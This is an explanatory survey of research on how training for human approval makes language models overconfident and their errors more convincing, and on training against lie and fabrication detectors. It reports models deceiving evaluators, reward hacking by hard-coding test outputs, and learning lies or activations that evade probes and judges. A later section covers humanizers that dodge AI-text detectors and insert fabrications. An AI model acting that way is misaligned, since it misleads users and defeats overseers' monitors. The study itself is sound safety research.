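In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write some answers cautiously and others authoritatively, and hid these instructions from the raters. Separate groups of raters scored the answers for quality, marked errors, and judged how assertive each answer sounded. The correlation between assertiveness and quality was 0.68, which may only mean that good answers sound more assertive. But when the researchers themselves checked a subset of the answers, they found that raters had missed more factual errors in the assertive ones. Cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, apparently because they were shorter and claimed less, yet raters thought they contained more.

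*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports a small bias against hedges in public datasets used to train reward models. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). So the raters slightly preferred plain statements that expressed neither certainty nor doubt.

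However, a plain statement sounds confident to readers. In another experiment from the same paper, 25 people saw a difficult question about a capital city and only the opening words of a chatbot's answer, such as "I think it's". They chose to rely on the chatbot about 90% of the time, whether the opening was emphatic or plain. When it contained a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Deleting a hedge is therefore enough to win a reader's trust, even without adding a word like "certainly".

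### Reward models learn the preference

*Relying on the Unreliable* also tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project on openings of this kind. The average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. Since the openings contained no answer, correctness could not have affected the scores.

Reward models usually turn scores into predicted choices with the formula

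probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If the reward model scored a plain answer 5.89 points above a hedged one, that gap would correspond to raters choosing the plain answer 99.7% of the time. In the datasets, raters chose plain text only about 9% more often than hedged text. The reward model may therefore have turned a slight preference into a near-certain one, although its scores for unfinished sentences may not carry over to full answers.

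In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used complete answers to test this reward model and four newer ones, including the leader on a standard benchmark. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to right and wrong answers. A good reward model that can tell right answers from wrong ones should score a right answer higher without the hedge and a wrong answer higher with it. All five models scored the plain version higher even when the answer was wrong. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

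Such a reward model gives a language model that is unsure of an answer a higher score for stating its guess flatly, whether the guess is right or wrong. Fein and colleagues weakened the bias by removing a single direction from the reward models' internal activations, and average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The reward models evidently did not need to penalize doubt to recognize good answers. But the researchers did not train any language models with these rewards, so they showed that the incentive exists but not how it affects what language models write.

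### Trained models sound surer

*Relying on the Unreliable* compared three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3: the base model, one fine-tuned on examples of good answers, and one trained with RLHF. The first two used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the RLHF version did the opposite. Meta's Llama 2 models showed the same reversal from the base version to the chat version. Released models can differ in other ways, so such comparisons can't show that the reward caused the reversal.

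Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, came closer to isolating the cause. They attached high or low confidence ratings to identical answers and found that reward models scored the high-confidence versions higher, even when people had rejected the answer. They then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with RLHF. Ordinary training generally made the models more accurate but their stated confidence less well calibrated. Models trained with a reward corrected for this bias were better calibrated than those trained with the uncorrected reward on the same kinds of prompts. This is good evidence that the reward itself causes overconfidence. However, the study measured ratings from 0 to 10 that the models gave on request, not the hedges they use unprompted.

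Hedges can become rare and still be informative. Across nine models from 2023, *Relying on the Unreliable* found expressions of confidence or doubt in only 5% of answers to ordinary prompts. When prompts drew out more of these expressions, emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. This fits the earlier calculation for a uniform penalty.

Overconfidence can also make readers worse at using later warnings. Participants whose simulated chatbot gave five emphatic wrong answers among its first 20 averaged 86% in later rounds where its wording matched its accuracy, compared with 98% for those whose chatbot had instead hedged on five right answers.

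### When wrong answers become more convincing

Besides hedges, readers may notice other warning signs, such as an argument that contradicts itself or a program that is obviously broken. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025) tested whether training on human approval makes such errors harder to spot. It is the best-known experiment on the subject.

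The researchers used two tasks. In QuALITY, a reading test, each question was about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They kept two possible answers to each question, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. In APPS, a programming test, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all its test cases (34 on average).

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 7B with two reward models. The task-specific reward was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such questions, and the general reward was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded a version of DeepSeek-Coder 7B for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

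The researchers then recruited people to judge answers the models gave before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per dataset. For QuALITY, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For APPS, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. None of them knew which version of the model had produced an answer, and they earned more money for correct judgments.

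| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely did. The last row shows what Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved. With the task-specific reward, it rose by 24.1 points on QuALITY and by 18.3 on APPS. In error detection, these approvals count as misses, so recall on QuALITY fell from 59.0% to 34.9%. They calculated the rate only on questions that both versions got wrong, so the rise was not due to a different set of questions. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were less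 accurate than random guessing.

Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible people don't account for the change. Reduced effort doesn't explain it either. On QuALITY, evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained one did so more convincingly. On a question about open-access journals, the original model gave only a general argument for its wrong answer. The trained model supported the same answer with made-up quotations full of economic figures, and an evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree. The trained model also contradicted itself less often. On programming tasks, the trained model's incorrect programs often passed every test the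 evaluators wrote, and were harder to follow because they had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the model became more accurate and its errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than RLHF itself, made the errors convincing.

### The fault in the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs may account for much of the result. On QuALITY, both reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding plausible, not for being true.

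The language model was little better off, because the code cut each story to its first few hundred tokens. Chandna and his co-authors had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified 88.6% of the shortened stories in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set as lacking the information needed to identify the right answer. Without that information, a model can usually only guess and then write a convincing argument for its answer.

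The three researchers first reran the original code with the general reward, and the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, switching to the newer Llama 3.1 8B because Llama 2 could not take in such long texts. They also rewrote the prompts and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70% during training, compared with 50% for guessing.

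It isn't clear how much each change contributed. Removing the full stories again while keeping the other changes left accuracy close to chance, but did not bring back the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy. However, requiring that pattern is a stricter test than the one Wen and colleagues relied on. If accuracy stays flat while arguments become more persuasive, people will still approve more wrong answers.

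The reanalysis did not directly retest either headline figure. The 24.1-point increase came from the task-specific reward, which had the same missing stories, but the researchers did not retrain it. The 18.3-point figure came from APPS, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged the dense code that confused evaluators, but nobody retrained the model without it. The researchers also did not repeat the human study, so although their corrected model makes fewer errors, it is unknown whether people would catch the remaining ones.

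The original researchers replied that they had made the reward models flawed on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They said they had never prompted the models they were training to deceive, or rewarded them for deceiving human evaluators. They also pointed out that popular training software often shortens texts. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended, but accept that intention is a matter of degree.

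The reply fairly defends using an imperfect reward. But the human evaluators could consult the passage for three minutes, while the reward models never saw it. Hiding most of the story from the language model is harder to justify, because the model then can't earn a high reward by being right. The original experiment mostly tested a model that could not know the answer, and such a model can learn to hide its errors much more easily than it can learn to avoid them. The corrected experiment tested a model that could find the answer. Together they suggest that training for approval leads to more convincing errors mainly on questions where neither the model nor its judge can check the facts.

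### Pleasing readers who are looking for a machine

Optimization against a model of human judgment can fool real people even without the faults in the QuALITY experiment. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) provides evidence of this, though it concerns machine authorship rather than falsehood. Participants read self-descriptions, some machine-written, and judged which came from a person. They took first-person speech and mentions of family as signs of a human writer. They were also 5% more likely to attribute a text with grammatical problems to a machine, although such texts were 15% less likely to be machine-written.

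Because people shared these habits, a classifier could learn to predict their judgments. The researchers used such classifiers to produce machine-written descriptions meant to seem especially human. In three further experiments, participants judged these descriptions to be human 65.7% of the time, more often than either ordinary machine text or text written by people.

The classifier served as a reward model, and what it had learned also applied to real readers. The optimization partly exploited cues that were already wrong, so readers lost little reliable evidence but became easier to fool.

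### How much of the confidence comes from raters?

Studies of raters, datasets and several generations of reward models all find an incentive to sound sure, so that incentive is well established, but the size of its effect on the chatbots people use is uncertain. The training experiments by Leng and Wen used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and other stages of training can also make a model overconfident.

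*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that the use of hedges and emphatic phrases varies by subject in the text models are first trained on. A model may therefore hedge more about one subject than another because human writers do, even if it is equally accurate on both. The paper also suggests that the example answers used in fine-tuning can introduce further biases.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how these later stages together affect the probabilities that models assign to their answers. They asked five base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 factual questions. After post-training, wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95% were 10 to 35 times as common. Part of the increase reflects greater confidence in general, since right answers at that level became more common too. But answers at that level also became less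 reliable. According to the paper's counts, 96% to 97% of them were right in the base models, compared with 74% to 89% in the post-trained ones.

Huang and colleagues followed one Llama model through its training and found that learning to imitate example answers first narrowed its range of likely answers. Training on preferences then widened the gap between its most likely answer and the alternatives. Human approval is therefore only part of the explanation. Post-training also made it less useful to ask the same question repeatedly and check whether the answer changes. The AUROC of this check for separating right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 after post-training, because the later versions often repeated the same made-up answer.

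The confidence a model states in words can differ from the probability it gives its answer. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight multiple-choice or classification tasks. They asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 and compared the rating with the probability it gave its chosen option. Across individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135, so one measure accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other.

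The correlation between models' confidence ratings and their internal probabilities was slightly higher in instruction-tuned models than in base models (0.172 against 0.118), though the difference could be chance. If post-training had simply cut the link between the two, the correlation should have been lower. The calibration error of the ratings clearly got worse, rising from 0.191 to 0.287. Many instruction-tuned models gave ratings near the top of the scale for almost everything. Their internal probabilities were also often close to 1, which left little variation for the ratings to reflect.

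Adding criticism, praise or even irrelevant text to the prompt also inflated the confidence ratings and weakened their link to the internal probabilities. The ratings were still somewhat useful in a small test with GPT-4.1 nano, where the researchers sampled 16 answers to each question and chose the final answer by vote. Weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence raised accuracy from 73.1% to 78.3%.

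Zhang and colleagues compared finished models, so they could not tell which part of training was responsible. Also, a confidence rating given on request may not behave like an unprompted "probably". To measure how many warnings are lost by training for human approval, a developer could train the same model twice, once with an ordinary reward model and once with a reward model that doesn't penalize hedges, then count the hedges in each version's wrong answers. Leng and colleagues did much the same for numerical ratings, but none of these studies has tested hedges in ordinary answers this way.

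## When a fabrication detector supplies the reward

Training on readers' approval discourages only the fabrications that readers notice. A developer can instead base the reward on a fabrication detector. This is the most direct test of whether a penalty makes a model fabricate less or just hide its fabrications better, because researchers can check the answers separately and see whether the falsehoods disappeared along with the detector's flags.

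### What the detector reads

A probe reads a model's activations, whereas a judge model reads the text. Researchers either apply the probe to the activations of the model being trained (a live probe) or run the finished text through a copy saved before training and apply the probe to that copy's activations (a frozen probe).

When a probe reads a frozen copy of the model, its score depends only on the text the copy receives, so the model in training can lower the score only by writing something different. A live probe reads the model in training itself, which could also lower the score by producing the same text with different activations. That would be more worrying, because other tools for inspecting the model might stop working too.

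Freezing the probe therefore blocks only one of the two ways to conceal fabrication. The frozen probe still scores text, although it can use whatever the original model learned about the subject.

Some developers also penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, according to *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). The paper reports a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that such penalties can leave the bad behaviour in place while the reasoning stops revealing it.

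### Lies that pay if nobody catches them

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) wanted to find out when such training produces honesty. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question about it, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the background. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

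Cundy and Gleave trained a probe on 5% of the examples and used it to label the rest. A truthful answer earned 1 point, a lie the probe detected lost 1, and a lie it missed earned 2. The higher score for missed lies represents raters who prefer a false answer when they can't tell it is false. The researchers turned these scores into preferences between answers, fitted a reward model to them, and used that model to train Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

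A model that lied without any idea of which lies the probe would miss would earn an average of

2 − 3 × recall

so lying would beat the truth only if recall were below one-third. Yet after training with a probe whose recall was 57%, the model lied in 93% of its answers. Blind lying would have earned 0.29 points on average, against 1 for the truth, so the model must have learned to tell lies of the kind that the probe missed.

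The detector's recall was the first of three factors that decided the outcome. At 95% recall, only 8% of the trained model's answers were lies, compared with 22% of the original Llama's. When recall was below roughly 70% to 75%, the share of lies jumped to over 85%. In this dataset, raising recall from about 68% to 91% raised the false positive rate only from 0.1% to 1%.

False positives did not harm the training signal in the main experiment, because an expensive but reliable labeller reviewed every flagged answer. In a cheaper version without this review, truthful answers lost points when the probe wrongly flagged them. Lying became more common again at the highest recalls, where false positives were most frequent.

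The second factor was exploration. The results so far come from GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one of those answers is a lie that scores well, the model can learn to repeat it. Under direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns only from pairs of answers written in advance. With the same labels, DPO kept the lying rate under 25% at realistic levels of recall.

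A small study of toxic language supports the same conclusion. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used a probe to choose the preferred answers for DPO. Toxic responses fell from 23% to 14%, and two probes not used in training still had an AUROC of 0.94 afterwards. They ran each condition only once and tested it on 100 prompts, so the figures are rough.

The third factor was the KL penalty. When the detector's recall was about 68%, a weak penalty (β below 0.05) led to undetected lies in around 90% of answers, while a strong enough penalty reduced lying to close to zero. At 91% recall, the penalty made much less difference.

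Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, found something similar in programming tasks where a model could cheat by writing the expected test results into its code. Training against a deception probe sometimes led the model to hide its cheating, but sufficiently high KL and detector penalties together could produce an honest model.

Two features of Cundy and Gleave's experiment limit what it can show about fabrication. The prompt always contained the truth, so the model never lacked the knowledge to answer honestly. The KL penalty also kept the model close to its starting version, which seldom lied. If a model already invents dates and references before this training, a KL penalty will help to preserve those fabrications.

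### Where a 58% reduction came from

In the experiment closest to everyday use, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (*Features as Rewards*, 2026) asked Google's Gemma-3-12B for long, detailed answers on subjects such as medicine, law and biography. An average answer contained about 64 checkable claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model with web search, found about 17.5 of them unsupported.

Prasad and colleagues trained several probes to imitate Gemini's verdicts. Two of them formed a monitor, in which one located the claims in an answer and the other flagged those that were probably false. The researchers then showed Gemma each flagged claim in a separate prompt and asked it to maintain, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections, and these scores made up most of the reward. During training, the reward probes ran on a frozen copy of Gemma.

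After training, fabrications fell by 58% in a test where the model wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim and the program used the reward probes to choose among them. The table shows the number of fabrications per answer, averaged over three runs.

| | Fabrications per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model without the monitor's help | 15.8 | 10 points |
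| Corrections placed in the answer as the model writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After subtracting the errors that corrections resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

The largest part of the drop in fabrications came from the effect of corrections on later text. Once an answer contained a correction, Gemma made fewer errors in the text that followed, apparently because the correction prompted more caution. Much of this effect did not require training. The original Gemma produced about 31% fewer fabrications when it was run with the same monitor and its own corrections were placed in the answer.

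Only the 10-point reduction shows what the reward did to the model's ordinary answers, so it is the relevant figure for someone who uses the trained model without the monitor. The reduction is modest but looks like real correction. The model was not simply saying less, since it made 63.4 claims per answer after training and 63.6 before. When the researchers instead fine-tuned Gemma on example corrections and retractions, its unaided fabrication rate did not fall, though they tested that version only once.

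The probes also kept working after training. The program resolved about the same share of errors whether it chose among the 32 responses using the frozen copy's activations or the trained model's own. Prasad and colleagues conclude that in their setting it was easier for the model to learn the behaviour than to evade the probe, though they add that further optimization might change this. One weakness is that Gemini supplied the verdicts for both the probes' training and the final evaluation, so a systematic error in its fact-checking could have affected both. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

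Training had a side effect on true claims. The monitor wrongly flagged about one per answer. The original Gemma stood by 29% to 44% of these, depending on the run, while the trained model stood by almost none. The reward had paid for good corrections and retractions but never for maintaining a claim. (The 13 points already allow for this, because the calculation counts each abandoned true claim as a new error.)

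A text judge did worse in the same project. In an earlier version, Prasad and colleagues used Gemma's own written judgements as its reward, and the model fabricated more. They think this happened because the judge was poor at telling good responses from bad ones. The experiment was too expensive to repeat with the final method, so the comparison is informal.

In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) used another frozen probe for a different target, withholding reward from padded reasoning, meaning steps that a model writes after its answer is already recoverable. On programming problems, a GPT-4.1 judge without access to the probe's scores rated 73% of the trained model's responses free of padding, compared with 49% after ordinary training. The probe still separated padded from unpadded reasoning perfectly.

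### Penalizing invented biographies

Wong, Engels and Nanda got more mixed results when they trained Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, to write one-paragraph biographies of famous people. The reward combined the share of claims that a fact-checking model could confirm from Wikipedia, the number of claims (up to 15) and the quality of the writing. They then doubled the weight on the number of claims, so the model could increase its reward by inventing them.

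The researchers tried to counteract this by penalizing answers that a detector flagged. Their "naive" judge and probe used standard settings. The improved judge was a more capable model with a lower threshold for flagging, and the training set included easier subjects. The improved probe also had a lower threshold, and the researchers dropped the answers it flagged from training instead of penalizing them. The table shows averages over ten runs. The number of claims comes from the paper's detail score, and the last column multiplies averages, so both are approximate.

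| | Claims per biography | Share confirmed | Unconfirmed claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.5 | 23% | 3.5 |
| Normal reward | 5.6 | 49% | 2.8 |
| Double weight on detail, no detector | 14.4 | 11% | 12.8 |
| With naive judge | 14.0 | 9% | 12.7 |
| With naive probe | 14.0 | 10% | 12.6 |
| With improved probe | 13.2 | 11% | 11.7 |
| With improved judge | 6.0 | 32% | 4.1 |

Wong and colleagues counted a biography as a failure if it was highly detailed but fewer than a fifth of its claims were confirmed. The naive detectors did not reduce these failures. The improved probe cut them by 9 percentage points, and the improved judge cut them by 86.2 points, eliminating nearly all of them.

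This is mostly correction, since the share of confirmed claims rose well above its level without a detector. But the biographies still contained about as many unconfirmed claims as before training. The improved judge had largely prevented the damage that the faulty reward would have done. Simply leaving the reward undistorted gave better results than any detector. (Some unconfirmed claims may be true, because the fact-checker saw only the beginning of each Wikipedia article.)

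The naive judge's failure is weak evidence of concealment, because the judge was already a poor detector. In a test on 93 biographies before it was used in training, it flagged 29% of the bad ones and 25% of the good ones. Penalizing both at nearly the same rate does little to train a model to stop inventing things. The probe's decline is stronger evidence, because even the improved version caught only about 30% of the bad biographies produced during training, compared with 68% in the earlier test.

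### When a detector's errors follow a pattern

Wong and colleagues studied how detectors fail, using a programming task with a loophole that let the model pass the tests without solving the problem. They used both real detectors and simulated ones, which they made by reversing correct verdicts at random. Simulated detectors that were 70% or 90% accurate matched or beat real detectors of the same or higher accuracy.

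Random errors change only the average reward for cheating, so a model cannot learn to exploit them. With the 90% detector, the researchers put the average reward at 0.8 points for cheating and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. But a real detector's errors follow a pattern, and training moves the model toward whatever the detector misses.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's fabrications come in two styles, with 90 of every 100 in the first. A patterned detector catches every fabrication in the first style and none in the second. A random detector catches each fabrication with a probability of 90%. Both start with a recall of 90%, and neither flags sound answers. The table uses the ideal formula for training with β = 0.5 to show how many fabrications remain, relative to the number of sound answers, for every 100 at the start.

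| Penalty | Patterned: fabrications left | Patterned: recall | Random: fabrications left | Random: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90% | 100 | 90% |
| 1 point | 22 | 55% | 17 | 90% |
| 2 points | 12 | 14% | 3 | 90% |

With the patterned detector, fabrications never fall below the 10 it cannot detect, and its recall drops sharply as the others disappear. Measuring recall before training would not reveal the difference between the two detectors.

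Real judges behaved accordingly in the programming task, where four judge models started with fairly similar accuracy, between 85% and 92%. The more capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, and the models trained against them generally ended up better at solving the problems. Letting a judge reason before giving its verdict helped one judge model and harmed another. Wong and colleagues recommend choosing a detector for its robustness and for uncorrelated errors, instead of for accuracy alone. However, a developer can measure accuracy on a fixed test set but may have to train a model against the detector to measure its robustness.

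### Why the results differ

Freezing only partly explains why some probes kept working. Prasad and colleagues' frozen probes did, but Cundy and Gleave's model learned to avoid a probe that also read the original model's activations. In Wong and colleagues' programming task, the probe read the activations of the model being trained. That model first found text that the probe scored wrongly, and changed its activations only after cheating had become common. A frozen probe would have been vulnerable to such text too.

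Researchers disagree about what causes the second stage. Taufeeque and colleagues found that activations drift during reinforcement learning with or without a detector penalty, and that the penalty encourages only changes in the text. They argue that theory predicts this for the type of algorithm used. Such an algorithm treats the penalty as a fixed number attached to an answer and adjusts that answer's probability, so it cannot directly favour one set of activations over another that would produce the same words.

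Wong and colleagues report that an ordinary penalty is enough to change the activations. In support of this, the change was concentrated in the layer the probe read and one nearby, which general drift would not obviously explain. It also disappeared when they dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them, even though some models still learned to cheat. The two groups used different tasks, so the theory may still hold in some settings, but developers should not rely on it to protect a live probe.

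The quality of the detector probably matters more than whether it reads text or activations. Judges did worse than probes in Prasad and colleagues' study but better in Wong and colleagues'. Prasad and colleagues had Gemma judge its own work, while their probe for flagging doubtful claims was trained on millions of verdicts on Gemma's answers and had an AUROC of 0.94. Wong and colleagues trained their probe on a general collection of fabrications, and its AUROC on biographies was only 0.68. They also built a probe from biographies, with an AUROC of 0.92, but did not use it to train the model.

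The other parts of the reward also matter. Cundy and Gleave rewarded an undetected lie twice as much as the truth, and Wong and colleagues gave extra reward for making more claims. In both cases, a model that evaded the detector could earn reward for false statements. Prasad and colleagues' model had no comparable reward, because the training scored only its responses to flagged claims.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive a condition for how such incentives work out. In one of their tasks, a model has to say whether a program is correct. The answer "correct" earns b points without any check. The answer "buggy" earns r points, but only if the model supplies an input that makes the program fail, which it manages with probability p. On a buggy program, honesty pays better on average if

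p × r / b > 1

If p is 0.735, as it was for one of their models, and r is 1, honesty earns more reward than bluffing when b is 0.5 (a ratio of 1.47) but not when b is 0.8 (a ratio of 0.92). None of their runs that began with a ratio above 1 ended with the model bluffing on nearly every item. Some honesty also survived when the ratio began slightly below 1, because p can rise as the model improves. On logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, four runs with a real checker recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty. Four other runs rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start, and all collapsed into bluffing.

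This fits the earlier point that correction is more likely when a model can already give a good answer. Similarly, in Wong and colleagues' programming task without a detector, the model learned to cheat in every run on the hard problems but in only 60% of runs on the easy ones.

Rewarding one kind of honesty too heavily causes other errors. When Bottman and Oblomkov raised the ratio to 3, two models labeled about half of the correct programs buggy. Prasad and colleagues' model abandoned true claims for a similar reason.

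It is harder to settle how strong the penalty should be. In Wong and colleagues' programming task, light penalties failed to stop the cheating, and heavier ones worked better but tended to change the activations more. When the penalty was heaviest and rose in proportion to the probe's score, 40% of runs ended with the model giving useless answers that the probe did not flag. Taufeeque and colleagues obtained honest models with strong penalties and strong KL regularization, whereas Wong and colleagues set the KL weight at only 0.001. This may explain why their results differ, but nobody has varied both penalty strength and KL weight on a fabrication task.

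### Detectors kept out of training

Cundy and Gleave recommend that developers keep one detector out of training and use it to check the result. This detector has to differ enough from the one used in training. Wong and colleagues took programs from three runs in which the training judge's accuracy had fallen by 43 points and gave them to three judges that the model had never trained against. The accuracy of these judges fell by 30, 33 and 34 points. The uncertainty is wide, from about 12 to 51 points, but choosing a second judge model from a different company evidently doesn't guarantee an independent check. The judges may share weaknesses, and they all received the same instructions.

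Probes kept out of training have done better so far. When Bottman and Oblomkov's model ended up bluffing on logic puzzles, a simple probe fitted beforehand could still recover the right answer from its activations. The probes that Wehner and Fritz kept out of training also stayed accurate. Neither study used a live probe as a penalty during reinforcement learning, the setting where Wong and colleagues saw activations change.

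A reserved detector can also be the same probe with a lower threshold. Many of the lies from Cundy and Gleave's 93% deceptive model scored just under the training threshold but well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

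## Can detectors of machine-written text keep up?

A developer who trains a model against a fabrication detector controls both, but nobody controls both sides of the contest over machine authorship. Schools and publishers use detectors to find undisclosed chatbot text, and students and authors use humanizers to get past them. Some companies sell both kinds of tool. *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Grammarly offers teachers a check for signs of AI in a document's history, while the same app rewrites phrases that might set off a detector.

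### How a detector scores a text

The older method measures how predictable the words are. A language model reads the text and gives, at each point, the probability of the token that actually comes next. The usual summary is

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the tokens)

A text's perplexity is 10 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, and 40 if it gives every token a probability of 1/40. Chatbots tend to choose likely tokens, so low perplexity is a sign that a machine wrote the text. Epoch AI, a research group that tested three detectors in June 2026, reports that the commercial detector GPTZero combines perplexity with "burstiness", which is how much the predictability varies across the text.

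The subject and genre of a text also affect its perplexity, whoever wrote it. The free detector Binoculars partly corrects for this by using two language models. It compares the text's perplexity under the first model with the perplexity of the second model's predictions under the first, so an unusual subject raises both numbers.

The newer method trains a classifier on examples of human and machine writing. Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), in *DAMAGE*, describe how their company, Pangram, does this. They start with human texts from before 2022 and ask a chatbot to match each one with a text of the same length on the same topic, so that the classifier can't use length or topic to tell them apart. They then run the trained classifier on a large collection of human writing and find the texts it wrongly flags. They add those texts and new machine counterparts to the training data and train again,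 which concentrates the training on the human writing that most resembles a chatbot's.

A trained detector can still learn cues that hold only in its training data. *Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness* (Xia, 2026) found that trained detectors lost much of their accuracy on new prompts, models and subjects, and linked the losses to shifts in surface features such as verb tense and pronoun frequency.

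Whether a text is flagged can depend more on the detector than on the text. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 free detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT. One detector based on predictability flagged all of them as machine-written, a classifier trained on GPT-2's output flagged 93%, and Binoculars flagged almost none. Park and colleagues used each detector as distributed, so some of the worst might do better with a different threshold. A low false positive rate does not by itself show that a detector is good, because a detector that never flags anything has a rate of zero.

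Park and colleagues also compared each manuscript with its professionally edited version. Company rules allowed editors to use AI only to catch mechanical errors. After editing, the false positive rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6% for MAGE, a classifier, but rose from 25.2% to 31.6% for Fast-DetectGPT, which measures how predictable text is. Both versions had the same author and content, so these detectors were reacting to style. For about half of the 13 detectors, however, the change was too small to matter in practice.

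### How retraining answers a humanizer

Masrour and colleagues examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools, some of which were language models instructed to write more like a person. They sorted the tools into three tiers by quality and had GPT-4o choose the more fluent of the original and rewritten versions of each passage. It chose the rewritten version 26% of the time for the best tier and 3% for the worst.

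Removing signs of machine authorship from a text can add fabrications to it. Some of the worst tools inserted invented citations, such as "(Westwood, 2013)". Better-known tools can fabricate too. Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on text rewritten by the humanizer StealthGPT, and they print several of the rewrites. Where GPT-4.1 had written that many people of short stature prefer the term "little people", StealthGPT attributed the advice to a 2017 recommendation by "The Council of Mayo Clinic", which GPT-4.1 had not mentioned. In another rewrite, about a bill that had failed in a Senate vote, StealthGPT added that it failed partly "thanks to a recent court loss".

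Humanizers also help machine text evade detection, at least by a detector that was not trained on their output. In Masrour and colleagues' test on academic writing, GPTZero detected 99.7% of the machine text before rewriting and about 60% afterwards, at a false positive rate of 5%.

To fix this, the researchers added rewritten text to Pangram's training data. They ran both human and machine essays through the better humanizers and kept the original labels, so a human essay still counted as human after rewriting. If they had rewritten only the machine essays, the classifier could have learned to treat a humanizer's quirks as signs of machine writing, which would help little against a humanizer with different quirks. Because both kinds were rewritten, those quirks don't help predict the label, and the classifier has to rely on traces of the original chatbot that survive rewriting. The retrained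 detector also caught text from humanizers it had not trained on, and it remained fairly accurate when the researchers fine-tuned a model to evade it.

Training detectors to catch more humanized text also produces more false alarms. When Masrour and colleagues included text from low-quality humanizers in training, the detector wrongly flagged much more human writing. Pangram also says it has internal models that catch humanized text almost perfectly, but does not release them because they flag too many human authors. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, but the trade-off is plausible because clumsy humanizers produce awkward prose like some that people write.

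### Two tests with opposite verdicts

Jabarian and Imas found that at least one detector could keep up. They took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and had four chatbots each write a counterpart to every passage. They then tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and RoBERTa, an old open-source classifier.

The three commercial detectors did well on passages of ordinary length, whichever chatbot wrote them. Pangram's AUROC never fell below 0.997, and GPTZero's ranged from 0.96 to 1. Short texts were harder to detect, and on reviews and blog posts of under 50 words, Pangram missed up to 7% of the machine-written text and GPTZero up to 20%. RoBERTa did little better than guessing on texts of any length.

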